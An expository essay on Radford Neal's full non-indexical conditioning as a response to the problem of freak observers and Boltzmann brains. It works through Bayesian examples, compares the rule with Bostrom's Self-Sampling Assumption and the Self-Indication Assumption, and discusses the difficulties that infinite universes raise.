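# Radford Neal's full non-indexical conditioning and the problem of freak observers

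## Why freak observers threaten scientific evidence

Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) is a rule for weighing evidence in a universe that may hold a very large number of observers. The statistician Radford Neal (2006) proposed it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* to resolve several linked puzzles in the philosophy of probability, including the problem of freak observers. A freak observer is someone whose evidence is misleading by chance, such as an astronomer whose instrument failed in a rare way, or a brain that formed at random out of drifting matter, with memories of things that never happened. Such observers hardly matter in a small universe, but they are practically certain to exist in a large enough one, and their existence seems to make it impossible to learn anything from observation.

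### "Someone measured 2.7 kelvin"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the difficulty in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Random physical processes have some tiny chance of producing almost any arrangement of matter, including a human brain in any given state. If these processes occur often enough, they produce every such state. So a cosmology with enough space and randomness implies that for every experience a human could have, somebody somewhere has it. Bostrom calls a universe like this a Big World.

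Now take any observation, and treat as your evidence the bare fact that someone made it. Every Big World theory gives that fact a probability of about one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a theory $T$ after evidence $E$ is

$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E)}$$

and if $P(E \mid T)$ and $P(E)$ are both about one, you end up believing $T$ exactly as much as you did before you looked.

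Bostrom illustrates the problem with the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, whose temperature astronomers measure at about 2.7 kelvin. He compares the accepted theory with a perverse rival on which the true temperature is 3.1 kelvin, and supposes that both theories describe a Big World. On the rival theory, nearly everyone who measures the radiation gets 3.1, but a few unlucky people get 2.7. "Someone measured 2.7 kelvin" is therefore true on both theories and gives no reason to prefer the right one.

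This threat grows with the number of observers. Suppose that one measurement in a billion goes wrong and, for simplicity, that a wrong measurement always gives the other theory's value. If the true temperature is 3.1 K and $N$ observers each measure it once, the chance that at least one of them reads 2.7 K is $1-(1-10^{-9})^N$.

| Observers who measure | Chance that someone reads 2.7 K if the truth is 3.1 K | Factor by which "someone read 2.7 K" favours the 2.7 K theory |
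|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000001 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.99995 | 1.00005 |

A reading that is superb evidence when there is a single observer becomes worthless when there are ten billion, even if their instruments are just as accurate. Ten billion observers is not many by cosmic standards. Neal thinks the observable universe quite likely has more than a billion inhabited planets, and a billion would still be far fewer than one per galaxy.

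Bostrom does not believe the conclusion. Astronomers revise their theories in response to satellite data, and presumably this is not irrational. If the argument were sound, they could learn from the data only that they live in a Big World, and after that any further observation would be a waste of money. The problem would extend beyond cosmology, because the derivation does not depend on what the theory is about.

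In a companion article, *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) explains how this problem differs from ordinary scepticism. The sceptic points out that you might be dreaming, whereas here physics gives a positive reason to think that every possible illusion really occurs. The problem is also much worse than the familiar one, due to Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, that one can always keep a theory logically compatible with the data by adjusting some background assumption, because in a Big World the rival theories even give the data the same probability.

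Stipulating that our observations are accurate, a response Bostrom considers, doesn't solve the problem, because the processes that produce deluded brains also produce small real environments. A universe with background radiation at 3.1 K would contain a few places where the radiation really is at 2.7 K and a competent astronomer correctly says so. The stipulation might save some claims about objects too big to arise by fluctuation, such as superclusters of galaxies, but it would do little for claims about smaller things.

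### Bad instruments and random brains

Bostrom's freak observers are brains that form by chance. Black holes evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation, and because the process is random, there is a minuscule chance that one will emit a brain that has the experience of reading an instrument, though no instrument exists. Molecules in a gas cloud could also collide and form a brain. Cosmologists now call these Boltzmann brains, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in 1895 that the orderly region we see around us might be a chance fluctuation in a disordered universe. *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (Elga 2025) defines a Boltzmann brain as a randomly formed configuration of matter that is conscious.

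Neal thinks the exotic cases are a distraction. Brains would condense out of gas only in a universe vastly larger than the part we can see. Equipment failure, noise, incompetence and fraud are much more common, and Neal estimates that a given scientific observation almost always has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, which is why the example uses that figure. Since these ordinary errors raise the same problem, doubting the physics of black holes does not remove it.

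The two sorts of freak observer differ in how much they get wrong. An astronomer with a faulty instrument has lived a real life and is wrong about one number, whereas a Boltzmann brain is wrong about nearly everything, including whatever it seems to remember of the physics that led it to believe in Boltzmann brains.

### Bostrom's repair

Bostrom starts by pointing out that we know we measured 2.7 kelvin, which is more than knowing that someone did. Philosophers call this extra knowledge indexical information, meaning information about which observer, place or time is one's own. Even if you had a complete inventory of the universe that listed every astronomer and every reading, you would still learn something by finding out which astronomer you were.

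You need a further rule to use that information, because a theory about radiation does not by itself give a probability for your being one astronomer rather than another. Bostrom's rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), says you should reason as if you were picked at random from a set of observers called your reference class. He motivates it with a dungeon of a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who cannot see the outside should be 90 per cent confident of being in a blue cell, however the prisoners were placed, even if not at random.

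When we apply this to the radiation, taking everyone who measures it as the reference class, the probability that *you* read 2.7 K is the fraction of the class that reads 2.7 K. That fraction is all but one in a billion if the 2.7 K theory is true, and one in a billion if the 3.1 K theory is true. Your reading therefore favours the 2.7 K theory by about a billion to one, however many observers there are. Freak observers still exist, perhaps in great numbers, but you are unlikely to be one of them as long as they are a small minority of the class.

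If the reference class contains only observers whose evidence is exactly like yours, then everyone in it reads 2.7 K under both theories, and the reading can't favour either one. Bostrom proves this and concludes that the class must include some observers who can tell themselves apart from you. A few people whose experience differs very slightly from yours are enough.

### Neal's quarrel with the reference class

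Neal accepts that SSA gives the right answer about the radiation, but he objects to its reliance on a reference class. The class excludes rocks and includes other astronomers, but it is unclear whether it should include chimpanzees, Neanderthals, or descendants of ours with computers in their brains. This choice can change the result when two theories predict different populations. Suppose, to take an artificial case, that there are 999 clever apes for every astronomer on the 2.7 K theory, none of whom measures anything, and no apes on the 3.1 K theory. If the class excludes the apes, your reading of 2.7 K favours the 2.7 K theory by a billion to one. If it includes them, only one member in a thousand reads 2.7 K on that theory, so the factor falls to a million, even though the evidence about the radiation is the same.

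SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument, which Neal discusses in the philosopher John Leslie's version. Roughly 60 billion humans have lived so far, and under SSA you are a thousand times more likely to be among them if there will only ever be $10^{11}$ humans than if there will be $10^{14}$. So if you began by thinking the two totals equally likely, you should now give odds of one to a thousand on the larger, in which humanity colonises the galaxy. This change is based on your place in the birth order alone, and it comes on top of whatever you already thought about asteroids and wars.

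Neal considers this absurd, mainly because the answer depends on who belongs to the reference class. If experiments showed that apes were cleverer than we had supposed, and we therefore added them to the class, we would have to change our forecast for interstellar travel. If our descendants will settle the galaxy only after putting computers in their brains, and we decide that such beings are not in the class, the pessimistic forecast may no longer follow.

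Bostrom is less bothered, and compares choosing a reference class to choosing a Bayesian prior (the probabilities one starts with before seeing the evidence), over which reasonable people may differ. Neal replies that a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas deciding whether an ape or a cyborg is one of us expresses an ethical judgement, if it expresses anything. He finds it unreasonable for an ethical judgement to change anyone's opinion on a matter of fact.

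Bostrom has a decent answer in the case of freak observers. Any non-arbitrary reference class slightly wider than the narrowest possible one gives the same verdict, that we are very probably not freaks. Bostrom treats this robustness as the mark of a scientifically respectable use of SSA. The Doomsday Argument lacks it, because it needs far-future people in the class and you are free to leave them out. The ape example shows that the robustness has limits, since with more than a billion apes per astronomer the evidence would favor the 3.1 K theory, but this takes a contrived pair of theories. Neal's complaint seems to be a stronger objection to SSA as a general rule than to its use on the background radiation.

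There is a way to make the class drop out altogether, which is to combine SSA with the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). This is the rule that your own existence favours theories in proportion to the number of observers they predict. For theories $A$ and $B$, write $|C|$ for the number of observers in the reference class and $|D|$ for the number who have the same data as you, with a subscript for the theory. The odds on $A$ against $B$ are then

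$$\frac{P(A)\,|C|_A\,\left(|D|_A/|C|_A\right)}{P(B)\,|C|_B\,\left(|D|_B/|C|_B\right)} = \frac{P(A)\,|D|_A}{P(B)\,|D|_B}$$

SIA multiplies a theory's weight by $|C|$, the size of the reference class, and SSA divides by it, so $|C|$ cancels as long as the class includes everyone who could have had your data. If you count the apes, SIA multiplies the odds on the 2.7 K theory by a thousand because its population is larger, and SSA divides them by a thousand because astronomers are rarer in it. The odds are again a billion to one, the same as if you leave the apes out. The two also cancel in the Doomsday Argument, where SIA raises the odds on the larger future by exactly the factor by which SSA lowers them.

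Bostrom rejects SIA because a believer in it could announce, before anyone had run the deciding experiment, that a cosmology with a trillion times more observers was a trillion times more likely to be true. Neal argues that if the choice of reference class makes no difference to the answer, reference classes are probably not the best account of why the answer is right. He drops both SIA and the self-sampling assumption in favour of FNC, which conditions on the existence of someone with all of one's memories and uses no indexical information.

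### Which theory, and which observer

Which theory the evidence supports (whether the radiation is at 2.7 K or 3.1 K) is a separate question from whether I am a freak observer, though the two are easy to confuse.

With ordinary error, learning which theory is true also settles whether you are a freak observer. In the simple example, if you read 2.7 K, you are a freak observer exactly when the 3.1 K theory is true. With Boltzmann brains, you could know which theory is true and still not know whether you are a freak observer. Suppose you were certain of a cosmology on which one evolved human and a thousand random brains all have your present memories. You could still wonder which of the thousand and one you were, and knowing more about what the universe contains would not help.

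The difference matters in practice to cosmologists. Maggiani's *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains* explains how the problem arises in ΛCDM, the current best-fit model of the universe. If the model holds forever, space keeps expanding but never cools below about $2\times10^{-30}$ kelvin. That is warm enough for brains to keep forming at random forever, eventually outnumbering ordinary observers, even among observers with exactly our evidence. Bostrom's assurance that freak observers are a tiny minority is then false, and a rule on which you are probably typical gives you reason to think you are a Boltzmann brain.

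Maggiani's worry extends to the first question, because if a theory implies that our data are almost certainly misleading, those data can hardly confirm it in the usual way. Elga concentrates on the second question, and on whether someone who became confident of being a Boltzmann brain could consistently stay confident. Neal addresses the first, and tries to show how a reading of 2.7 K can be evidence about the radiation even though someone somewhere would have got that reading anyway. He starts with universes small enough that they are unlikely to contain a second person with the same memories, so the question of which one you are does not come up.

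## How conditioning on all one's memories restores the evidence

To compare two theories under FNC, you take the odds you give them on ordinary scientific grounds and multiply by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the existence of someone with all your memories, including whatever you are perceiving and thinking now:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{evidence})}{P(B \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{someone has all your memories}\mid A)}{P(\text{someone has all your memories}\mid B)}$$

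The scientific knowledge behind your original odds stays out of the second factor, so that you don't count it twice.

Most of your memories look irrelevant to cosmology. Neal includes them anyway, because conditioning on an irrelevant fact doesn't change the answer, while leaving out a relevant one might. A weather forecaster would get the same forecast whether or not she took into account the name of her kindergarten teacher. In puzzles about observers, it is hard to tell beforehand which facts matter, and even a detail like the teacher's name affects the answer.

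### Twenty subjects and three coin flips

Neal introduces the rule with an experiment that involves no cosmology. A philosopher has recruited you and an unknown number of other people. You think the total number of subjects, $n$, is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. Each of you goes alone into a room, flips a fair coin three times and writes down the results. You get heads, tails, tails (HTT). What should you now believe about $n$?

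Suppose you use only the fact that some subject recorded HTT. Each subject has a 1/8 chance of doing so, so the chance that at least one of $n$ subjects does is $1-(7/8)^n$, and Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(n \mid \text{someone recorded HTT}) = \frac{1-(7/8)^n}{\sum_{k=1}^{20}\left(1-(7/8)^k\right)}$$

This probability rises from 0.0093 for one subject to 0.0690 for twenty. Neal objects that you had to record some sequence, so getting HTT in particular shouldn't change your mind about $n$. He also argues that being recruited by the philosopher at all should favour large experiments, and more strongly than these probabilities do.

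Indexical information fixes both faults. If the philosopher drew the subjects from a pool of $M$ people, the chance of picking you was $n/M$, and your chance of then flipping HTT was 1/8 whatever $n$ was. The $M$ and the 1/8 cancel, and the numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210, so the probability that there were $n$ subjects is $n/210$. An experiment with twenty subjects is now twenty times as likely as an experiment with one, whereas the cruder reasoning made it only about seven times as likely.

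FNC gives the same answer without any mention of *you*. You know that HTT was the result of a subject with your hair colour, your schooling, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding. Let $\epsilon$ be the tiny chance that a given subject has all these characteristics. The chance that at least one of $n$ subjects has them and also flips HTT is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{8}\right)^n \approx \frac{n\epsilon}{8}$$

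The $\epsilon/8$ cancels, and the answer is again $n/210$.

Everything depends on that approximation. Among twenty subjects, two or three will typically flip HTT, but one is enough to make "someone recorded HTT" true, and the others add nothing. With a description so rare that even one match is unlikely, you can neglect the chance of two. Each extra subject then adds the same amount to the chance of a match, which is why that chance is proportional to $n$. It doesn't take much detail to get there:

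| What you condition on | Chance that a given subject fits | Probability of 1 subject | Probability of 20 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTT alone | 1 in 8 | 0.0093 | 0.0690 |
| HTT and a trait that one person in ten has | 1 in 80 | 0.0051 | 0.0916 |
| HTT and a trait that one person in a thousand has | 1 in 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0952 |
| HTT and everything else you remember | Practically zero | 0.0048 | 0.0952 |

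### The reading of 2.7 kelvin

The same arithmetic deals with freak observers. Suppose that $N$ observers measure the background radiation, and that each has some tiny chance $\delta$ of sharing all your memories apart from the reading itself. If the temperature really is 2.7 K, practically anyone who shares your other memories also reads 2.7 K, so the expected number of matching observers, $m$, is about $N\delta$. If the temperature is 3.1 K, a match also requires a one-in-a-billion error, and the expected number is only $10^{-9}m$. For a large number of independent observers, the factor by which your evidence favours the 2.7 K theory is

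$$\frac{1-e^{-m}}{1-e^{-10^{-9}m}} \approx \frac{m}{10^{-9}m} = 10^9 \qquad \text{when } m \ll 1$$

With ten billion observers, the bare fact that someone read 2.7 K favored the 2.7 K theory by a factor of only 1.00005. FNC restores the full factor of a billion. In a 3.1 K universe of that size, about ten astronomers misread the radiation as 2.7 K, but it is extremely improbable that any of them shares all your other memories, such as those of your school and your breakfast. If the probability $\delta$ that a given observer has those memories is $10^{-30}$, say, the chance that someone has them and also reads 2.7 K is about $10^{-20}$ on the 2.7 K theory and $10^{-29}$ on the 3.1 K theory. Both probabilities are tiny, as the probability of any very detailed record is, but Bayes' theorem uses only their ratio.

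Strictly, the one-in-a-billion error rate must be the rate among people who remember what you remember. If you remember spilling coffee into the detector, the rate is higher and the factor smaller. A modest chance of duplicates changes the factor little. It is still about 995 million at $m = 0.01$, but becomes much smaller once matches are common.

Under SSA, limiting the reference class to people with exactly your evidence made the reading worthless. FNC uses the same narrow description, but the reading still counts as evidence because FNC takes into account the probability that anyone fits that description at all, which differs by a factor of a billion between the hypotheses.

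SSA and SIA together give the same ratio because they weight each theory by the expected number of observers who have your data. If the reference class has $|C|_A$ members on theory $A$, and each has a chance $\epsilon_A$ of having your memories, that number is $\epsilon_A|C|_A$. FNC weights each theory by the chance that at least one member has your memories, $1-(1-\epsilon_A)^{|C|_A}$, which is very close to $\epsilon_A|C|_A$ when that product is small. For the radiation, the class has $N$ members on both theories, and the two values of $\epsilon$ differ by a factor of a billion.

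Neal thinks FNC reaches the same result as combining SIA and SSA, but by saner reasoning. He illustrates this with the theory that all bacteria are intelligent. Earth has roughly $10^{21}$ bacteria for every human, so someone using SIA and SSA multiplies the odds on this theory by $10^{21}$ and then divides them by the same number. Someone using FNC never changes the odds, because intelligent bacteria don't make it any more likely that someone has your memories.

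Like SIA, FNC favours theories with more observers, just as it favoured experiments with more subjects. Neal admits that this exposes it to Bostrom's objection about cosmologies with a trillion times more observers. But he points out that only observers who might have had your memories count. If you have seen photographs of distant galaxies, planets in other galaxies can't produce your double, because the photographed galaxies would look different from there.

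Planets elsewhere in our own galaxy are a harder case. Neal uses the analogy of a photograph of a house that is either in India or in Canada. An expert on building styles could tell which, but anyone else has to treat both countries as possible. Likewise, someone who knew enough about the galaxy could probably work out where in it the Earth lies, and so rule out planets elsewhere as the source of these memories. The rest of us can't, so we have to treat those planets as possible sources. The probabilities in FNC may therefore reflect ignorance as well as physical chance. This reduces the preference for populous theories but doesn't eliminate it.

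### How large the universe can be

How big would the universe have to be before you should expect a second person with your memories? Neal gives a rough estimate. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons. If each neuron, with its thousands of connections, stores just one bit of useful information, the number of possible sets of memories is

$$2^{10^{11}} = 10^{\,0.30103\times 10^{11}} \approx 10^{3\times10^{10}}$$

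which is a number with thirty billion digits. Genetic differences hardly add to it. Of the three billion base pairs in the human genome, Neal supposes that 1 per cent could vary in a human-like species and that 1 per cent of those variations would be noticeable, which gives $4^{300{,}000}$, or about $10^{180{,}000}$, distinguishable individuals.

The number of observers is tiny by comparison. The observable universe has about $10^{11}$ galaxies with about $10^{11}$ stars each. Even if every star has an inhabited planet, with $10^{10}$ observers in each of $10^{10}$ generations, the total is $10^{42}$. For a duplicate to be likely, the whole universe would have to be about $10^{30{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ times larger than the part we can see. Dividing by the number of observers lowers that exponent by only 42, which is negligible compared with the hundred million already lost by rounding 0.30103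 to 0.3.

This estimate treats every possible set of memories as equally likely, which is certainly false. Nearly everyone remembers that the sky is blue, and what one neuron stores is correlated with what others store. The estimate should instead use the probability that an observer has your memories. If that probability is $2^{-H}$, so that your memories contain $H$ bits of real information, then the expected number of matches among $N$ observers is $N\,2^{-H}$.

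Since $10^{42}$ is about $2^{140}$, 140 bits of memory bring the expected number of matches in the observable universe down to one. Using 170 bits, out of a supposed hundred billion, brings it below a billionth. The order of a well-shuffled pack of cards contains about 226 bits, so if all $10^{42}$ observers each memorised a shuffled pack, the chance that anyone else's order matched yours would be about $10^{-26}$. No plausible correction for correlated memories would overturn the result for a universe the size of the observable one.

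The upper limit on size is much less certain. If only one bit in a hundred is informative, the exponent drops from thirty billion to three hundred million. The limit also depends on the observer, since a creature with very few memories would have duplicates in a far smaller universe than an adult human would. Neal (2011), in *Probability and Anthropic Reasoning in Small, Large, and Infinite Universes*, gives no figure and requires only that an observer with exactly your memories be unlikely to exist elsewhere. He argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough under that condition.

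### The boy born on a Wednesday

FNC needs no reference class, but the pseudonymous writer dadadarren argued that it still assumes something about how you came by your evidence. The argument, made in *Full Non-Indexical Conditioning Also Assumes A Self Sampling Process* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a variant of a well-known puzzle about children.

A couple has two children. You ask them to bring along a boy if they have one, and they do. The possibilities, in order of birth, are boy-boy, boy-girl and girl-boy, so the probability that both children are boys is 1/3. You ask the boy which day of the week he was born on, and he says Wednesday. The probability is still 1/3, since any other day would have told you just as much about his sibling.

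You ask a second couple with two children to bring a boy *born on a Wednesday* if they have one, and they do. There are 14 combinations of sex and weekday for each child, so 196 for the pair, all equally likely. Of these, 27 include a boy born on a Wednesday (14 + 14 − 1, to avoid counting the pair of Wednesday boys twice), and 13 of the 27 consist of two boys (7 + 7 − 1). The probability of two boys is now 13/27, or nearly a half.

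In both cases you know that the couple has a boy born on a Wednesday. With the first couple you met a boy and then learned a detail about him, but with the second couple you chose the detail and then searched for a boy who fitted it. dadadarren says FNC treats your memories in the second way, as if someone had written a complete description of you, searched the universe for a match and found one. But nobody made such a search, and you learned the details by opening your eyes and seeing whatever was there.

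If the detail can take $D$ equally likely values instead of seven, the second answer becomes $(2D-1)/(4D-1)$, which approaches 1/2 as the detail gets rarer. In that limit, each family counts in proportion to its number of boys, and FNC treats experiments with different numbers of subjects in the same way.

The crude reasoning in the coin experiment is also suspicious because any of the eight possible sequences would have favoured a larger $n$, and normally a result can't support a conclusion if every other possible result would have supported it too. It happens here because "someone recorded HTT" and "someone recorded HHH" can both be true. With twenty subjects, the probabilities of the eight statements of this kind add up to about 7.4, whereas the probabilities of the eight sequences *you* might record add up to one.

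The best reply comes from the principle of using all the evidence. In discussions on LessWrong, Neal has treated accounting for how you learned a fact as a special case of that principle. If a neighbour tells you that a family's older child is a boy, your evidence is the neighbour's answer to your question, not just the fact that the child is a boy.

With the first couple, you remember asking for any boy and meeting one with a particular face, voice and birthday. If a given boy has a chance $\delta$ of having all these features, a family with two boys has a chance of about $2\delta$ of containing such a boy. But the parents bring only one of their sons, so your chance of meeting such a boy is $\delta$, the same as with a one-boy family. The extra detail therefore leaves the answer at 1/3. With the second couple, you remember asking for a Wednesday boy, and the same method gives 13/27. So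 FNC gives the right answer for both couples, as long as your evidence includes what you asked for.

One could instead change the rule for updating. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) develops a form of conditioning in which two statements true in exactly the same circumstances can justify different updates if different facts make them true. FNC needs only the ordinary rule here, because your memory of the request is already part of the evidence.

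This reply works less well for your own existence, because you don't remember any request. *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers* (2024) points out that classical probability assumes an observer who exists before the experiment and regardless of its outcome. The person visiting the two couples is such an observer. So are you in the coin experiment, since you would have existed even if the philosopher had recruited someone else. That is why $n/M$ made sense and could serve as an independent check on FNC. There is no comparable pool of people from which a universe's observers are drawn.

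Neal gives an example that partly fills this gap. A sailor regularly visits two ports and stays with a woman in each, and both women want a child by him. He tosses a coin to decide. If it lands tails, he has a child with each woman. If it lands heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in *The Sailor's Guide to Ports*, which he has never read. You are his child. You and your mother know that he decided this way, but neither of you has seen the guide or knows whether he has another child. What is the probability that the coin landed heads?

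Your mother existed before the toss, so her reasoning is straightforward. She had a 1/2 chance of having his child on heads and was certain to have one on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. FNC gives you the same answer, because the birth of someone with your mother and your memories was half as likely on heads as on tails. If you reasoned as with the first couple, you would say that the sailor was going to have at least one child anyway, that you happen to be one, and that your other characteristics are incidental. You would then put heads at 1/2 and disagree with your mother, although you both know the same things. It is hard to accept that you could both be right about a coin toss, each from your own point of view.

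To justify 1/2, you would have to know something your mother does not. Neal suggests that this reasoning amounts to giving everyone a unique "essence" in addition to their memories, and conditioning on the existence of yours. It also requires that a second child would not have made your essence more likely to exist. That is at least as large an assumption as the one dadadarren finds in FNC.

Still, dadadarren is right that FNC makes an assumption. It scores a theory by the chance that a search for your description would succeed, and the axioms of probability don't determine whether that is the right score for an observer who could never have seen the search fail. The sailor's child problem makes the score plausible, but there the mother exists whichever way the coin lands. When the theories are about the whole universe, no observer exists regardless of which theory is true. *Probabilistic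 inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) also conditions on everything an observer believes about herself and her surroundings, but it explicitly adds a principle of random selection among the observers who share those beliefs.

The assumption makes little difference to the inference from the background radiation. If both theories predict $N$ observers, searching for your description succeeds with a probability of about $N\delta$ on the 2.7 K theory and $10^{-9}N\delta$ on the other. Picking an observer at random and then examining their memories gives $\delta$ and $10^{-9}\delta$. Either way, the reading favours the 2.7 K theory by a billion to one. The two methods give different results when the theories predict different numbers of observers, so the objection applies mainly to FNC's preference for populous universes. Picking an observer at random also requires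 saying which observers to pick from, which brings back the reference class.

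## What goes wrong when the universe contains duplicates

The reading of 2.7 kelvin kept its full force under FNC because a second person with your memories was so unlikely. In a large enough universe, that stops being true. If a theory predicts $m$ matching observers on average, and they arise independently of one another, the chance that at least one exists is

$$P(\text{at least one match}) = 1-e^{-m}$$

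Doubling the size of the universe doubles this chance when $m$ is small, but barely changes it when $m$ is large, because the chance is then already close to one.

Neal discusses only the two ends of this curve, universes with practically no duplicates and universes with infinitely many, but the formula also covers the sizes in between. In the running example, the factor favouring the 2.7 K theory is still $(1-e^{-m})/(1-e^{-m/10^9})$, which falls as $m$ grows:

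| Expected matches if the truth is 2.7 K ($m$) | Expected matches if the truth is 3.1 K | Factor favouring the 2.7 K theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10^{-15}$ | 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 | $10^{-9}$ | 630,000,000 |
| 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ | 1,000,000 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 1 |

The first few duplicates do little harm. Even with a thousand duplicates, the reading favours the right theory by a million to one, because a 3.1 K universe of the same size probably wouldn't contain even one person with your memories. The evidence fails completely only once misled duplicates are common. A better instrument allows more duplicates before this happens. With an error rate of one in a trillion, you could have a billion and still learn a great deal.

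The factors for a million and a billion matches are the same ones that "someone read 2.7 K" gave for a million and a billion astronomers. FNC has moved the problem from universes with a billion astronomers to universes with a billion copies of you. This is an enormous gain, since on Neal's estimate a universe needs to be about $10^{30{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ times the size of the observable one to hold a duplicate. But once duplicates appear, making the universe a billion times larger, which adds only nine to that exponent, is enough to ruin the evidence.

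The formula assumes independence. If a single event produced a thousand copies of you, $m$ would be a thousand times larger, but the chance of at least one match would be no higher than if it had produced one.

### Infinite universes

Neal says that the ratio is exactly one in an infinite universe. Theories of inflation, in which the early universe went through a burst of extremely rapid expansion, usually imply that space is infinite. They don't require distant regions to be alike or to differ, so every possible observer should exist infinitely many times, including people with exactly your memories. The probability that someone with these memories exists is then one, whatever else is true, and FNC no longer solves the problem of freak observers. Azhar and colleagues point out that currently favoured theories allow for very large universes, so one can't dismiss them as a philosopher's invention.

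The astronomer Brian Lacki (2021) gives an example in *The Noonday Argument*. If you watch a gram of some material for a century and see no radioactive decay, you should be able to conclude that its half-life is longer than a nanosecond. But in an infinite universe, some copy of you would see no decays even if the half-life were a nanosecond. The fact that someone just like you saw none therefore can't rule out that half-life, a result Lacki calls untenable.

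Neal's solution for now is to ignore infinity, as he says everyone does in everyday life. He finds it hard to believe that the difference between a vast but finite universe and an infinite one could matter to inferences about our small region. He thinks it more likely that the infinity will disappear when physicists understand the theory better, or that it will turn out to have little bearing on these questions. In an online discussion, he compared this to the position of a physicist in 1850 who knew of some puzzles about light but could trust that solving them wouldn't change predictions of when a bridge would collapse.

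The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Newtonian physics still worked for bridges despite the puzzles about light, but FNC in an infinite universe gives the wrong answer about every measurement, including routine ones like a load test on a bridge.

Neal also warns that people who make a fantastic assumption often keep using premises that it makes false. One of his examples is Newcomb's problem, in which a nearly infallible predictor offers you two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The usual argument for taking both is that the money is already in place, so your choice can't affect it. This argument assumes that there is only one of you, but Neal thinks that nobody could predict people so accurately without simulating their minds in detail, and that such a simulation would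 probably be conscious. You can't tell whether you are the simulation, and if you are, your choice does affect what goes into the second box.

An infinite universe might undermine other familiar premises in the same way. If everything happens somewhere, it is unclear why anyone should strive for a good outcome here. This is a decent reason to be careful, but it is not evidence that the universe is finite. Neal grants that the infinity may be unavoidable.

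Neal finds it difficult to imagine any situation in which the existence of duplicates would have observable consequences. He supposes that you live forever and eventually receive news from very distant regions. Taking in the news adds to your memories, and every addition makes a duplicate of you rarer.

Neal's last argument is that cosmologists can do a lot without infinity. Some string theorists believe that their theory permits a "landscape" of perhaps $10^{500}$ different sets of physical laws, with real universes that follow them. Neal imagines $10^{600}$ universes, each with $10^{350}$ galaxies. He gives each galaxy $10^{10}$ inhabited planets and each planet $10^{20}$ inhabitants in each of $10^{20}$ generations. That makes $10^{1000}$ observers, still far too few for a duplicate to be likely. About 3,300 bits of memory would be enough to reduce the expected number of matches to one.

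FNC works normally in this setting. Suppose that $10^6$ of the landscape's $10^{500}$ sets of laws fit your memories, and that a rival theory predicts a single set of laws, which also fits. FNC then favours the rival by $10^{494}$ to one, just as scientists usually favour a theory that makes a specific, correct prediction. Neal knows of no argument about the landscape that requires infinitely many universes. However, his comparison assumes that there are $10^{600}$ universes under both theories. Without that assumption, FNC's preference for larger universes would also affect the result.

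### The preference for larger universes

Suppose theory A predicts $10^{24}$ galaxies and theory B predicts $10^{12}$, with observers equally common in both, and that you find the two theories equally plausible. Someone with your memories is a trillion times more likely to exist if A is true, so FNC favours A by a trillion to one without any astronomical observations. This preference grows with the size of the universe until duplicates become likely, by which point it has reached about $10^{30{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ to one over a universe the size of the observable one. It then levels off because the probability that someone with your memories exists, $1-e^{-m}$, can't exceed one. FNC's preference for an infinite universe is therefore huge but finite.

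This makes it much harder to set infinity aside. Suppose you think there is only one chance in a trillion that the universe is infinite, and that otherwise it is about the size of the observable one, with $m$ around $10^{-3\times10^{10}}$. If your opinion about its size doesn't depend on the temperature of the radiation, the reading of 2.7 K favours the 2.7 K theory by

$$\frac{m+10^{-12}}{10^{-9}m+10^{-12}}\approx 1$$

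Both sums equal $10^{-12}$ to billions of decimal places, so the problem of freak observers returns even if you give an infinite universe only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being real.

A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* (2018) argued that, on views like FNC, we should become convinced that the universe is an infinite soup of random noise that occasionally forms Boltzmann brains. According to the commenter, this is the simplest hypothesis that gives our experience a probability of one, and no later experience could change our minds.

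Critics have concluded that Neal must give every universe with duplicates a prior probability of zero, which they consider unreasonable because such universes are consistent and cosmologists take them seriously. But in the calculation above, a nonzero prior well below $10^{-3\times10^{10}}$ would be enough, and nine or ten more zeros after the decimal point would preserve nearly all of the factor of a billion. I doubt this correction would satisfy the critics.

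No evidence could justify a probability with thirty billion zeros after the decimal point, and the only apparent reason to choose it is to protect the method.

Neal replies that nobody has good grounds for any prior about the size of the universe. He contrasts this with the question of where eels spawn. We can judge theories about eels from what we know of other fish and of ocean currents, and that knowledge rests on innate biases that natural selection has presumably kept roughly in line with the world. But there was no selection pressure for sound biases about cosmology. Suppose space is either a torus or a sphere, and that for some agreed reason the torus would have a trillion times the volume. It would seem arbitrary to favour the sphere by a trillion to one in advance, just to cancel the effect of FNC, but Neal thinks it is equally arbitrary to start with even odds.

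The physicist Ken Olum has proposed making this cancellation a general rule by giving each universe a prior probability inversely proportional to its size. Neal calls this "rather contrived". It also gives an infinite universe a prior of zero, which brings back the critics' original complaint.

Neal adds that supporters of the smaller theory could modify it to include a trillion separate universes like ours, after which FNC would no longer favour its rival. He admits that this is inelegant. He thinks some cosmological priors have a basis, for example when two theories of galaxy formation assume the same laws and differ only in how they approximate the consequences. But when theories differ in the size of the universe, he finds the priors too obscure to give clear grounds for rejecting FNC.

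A problem with this reply is that if priors about the universe's size are arbitrary, the weight of the 2.7 K reading is arbitrary too, because it depends on how much probability you give to universes with duplicates.

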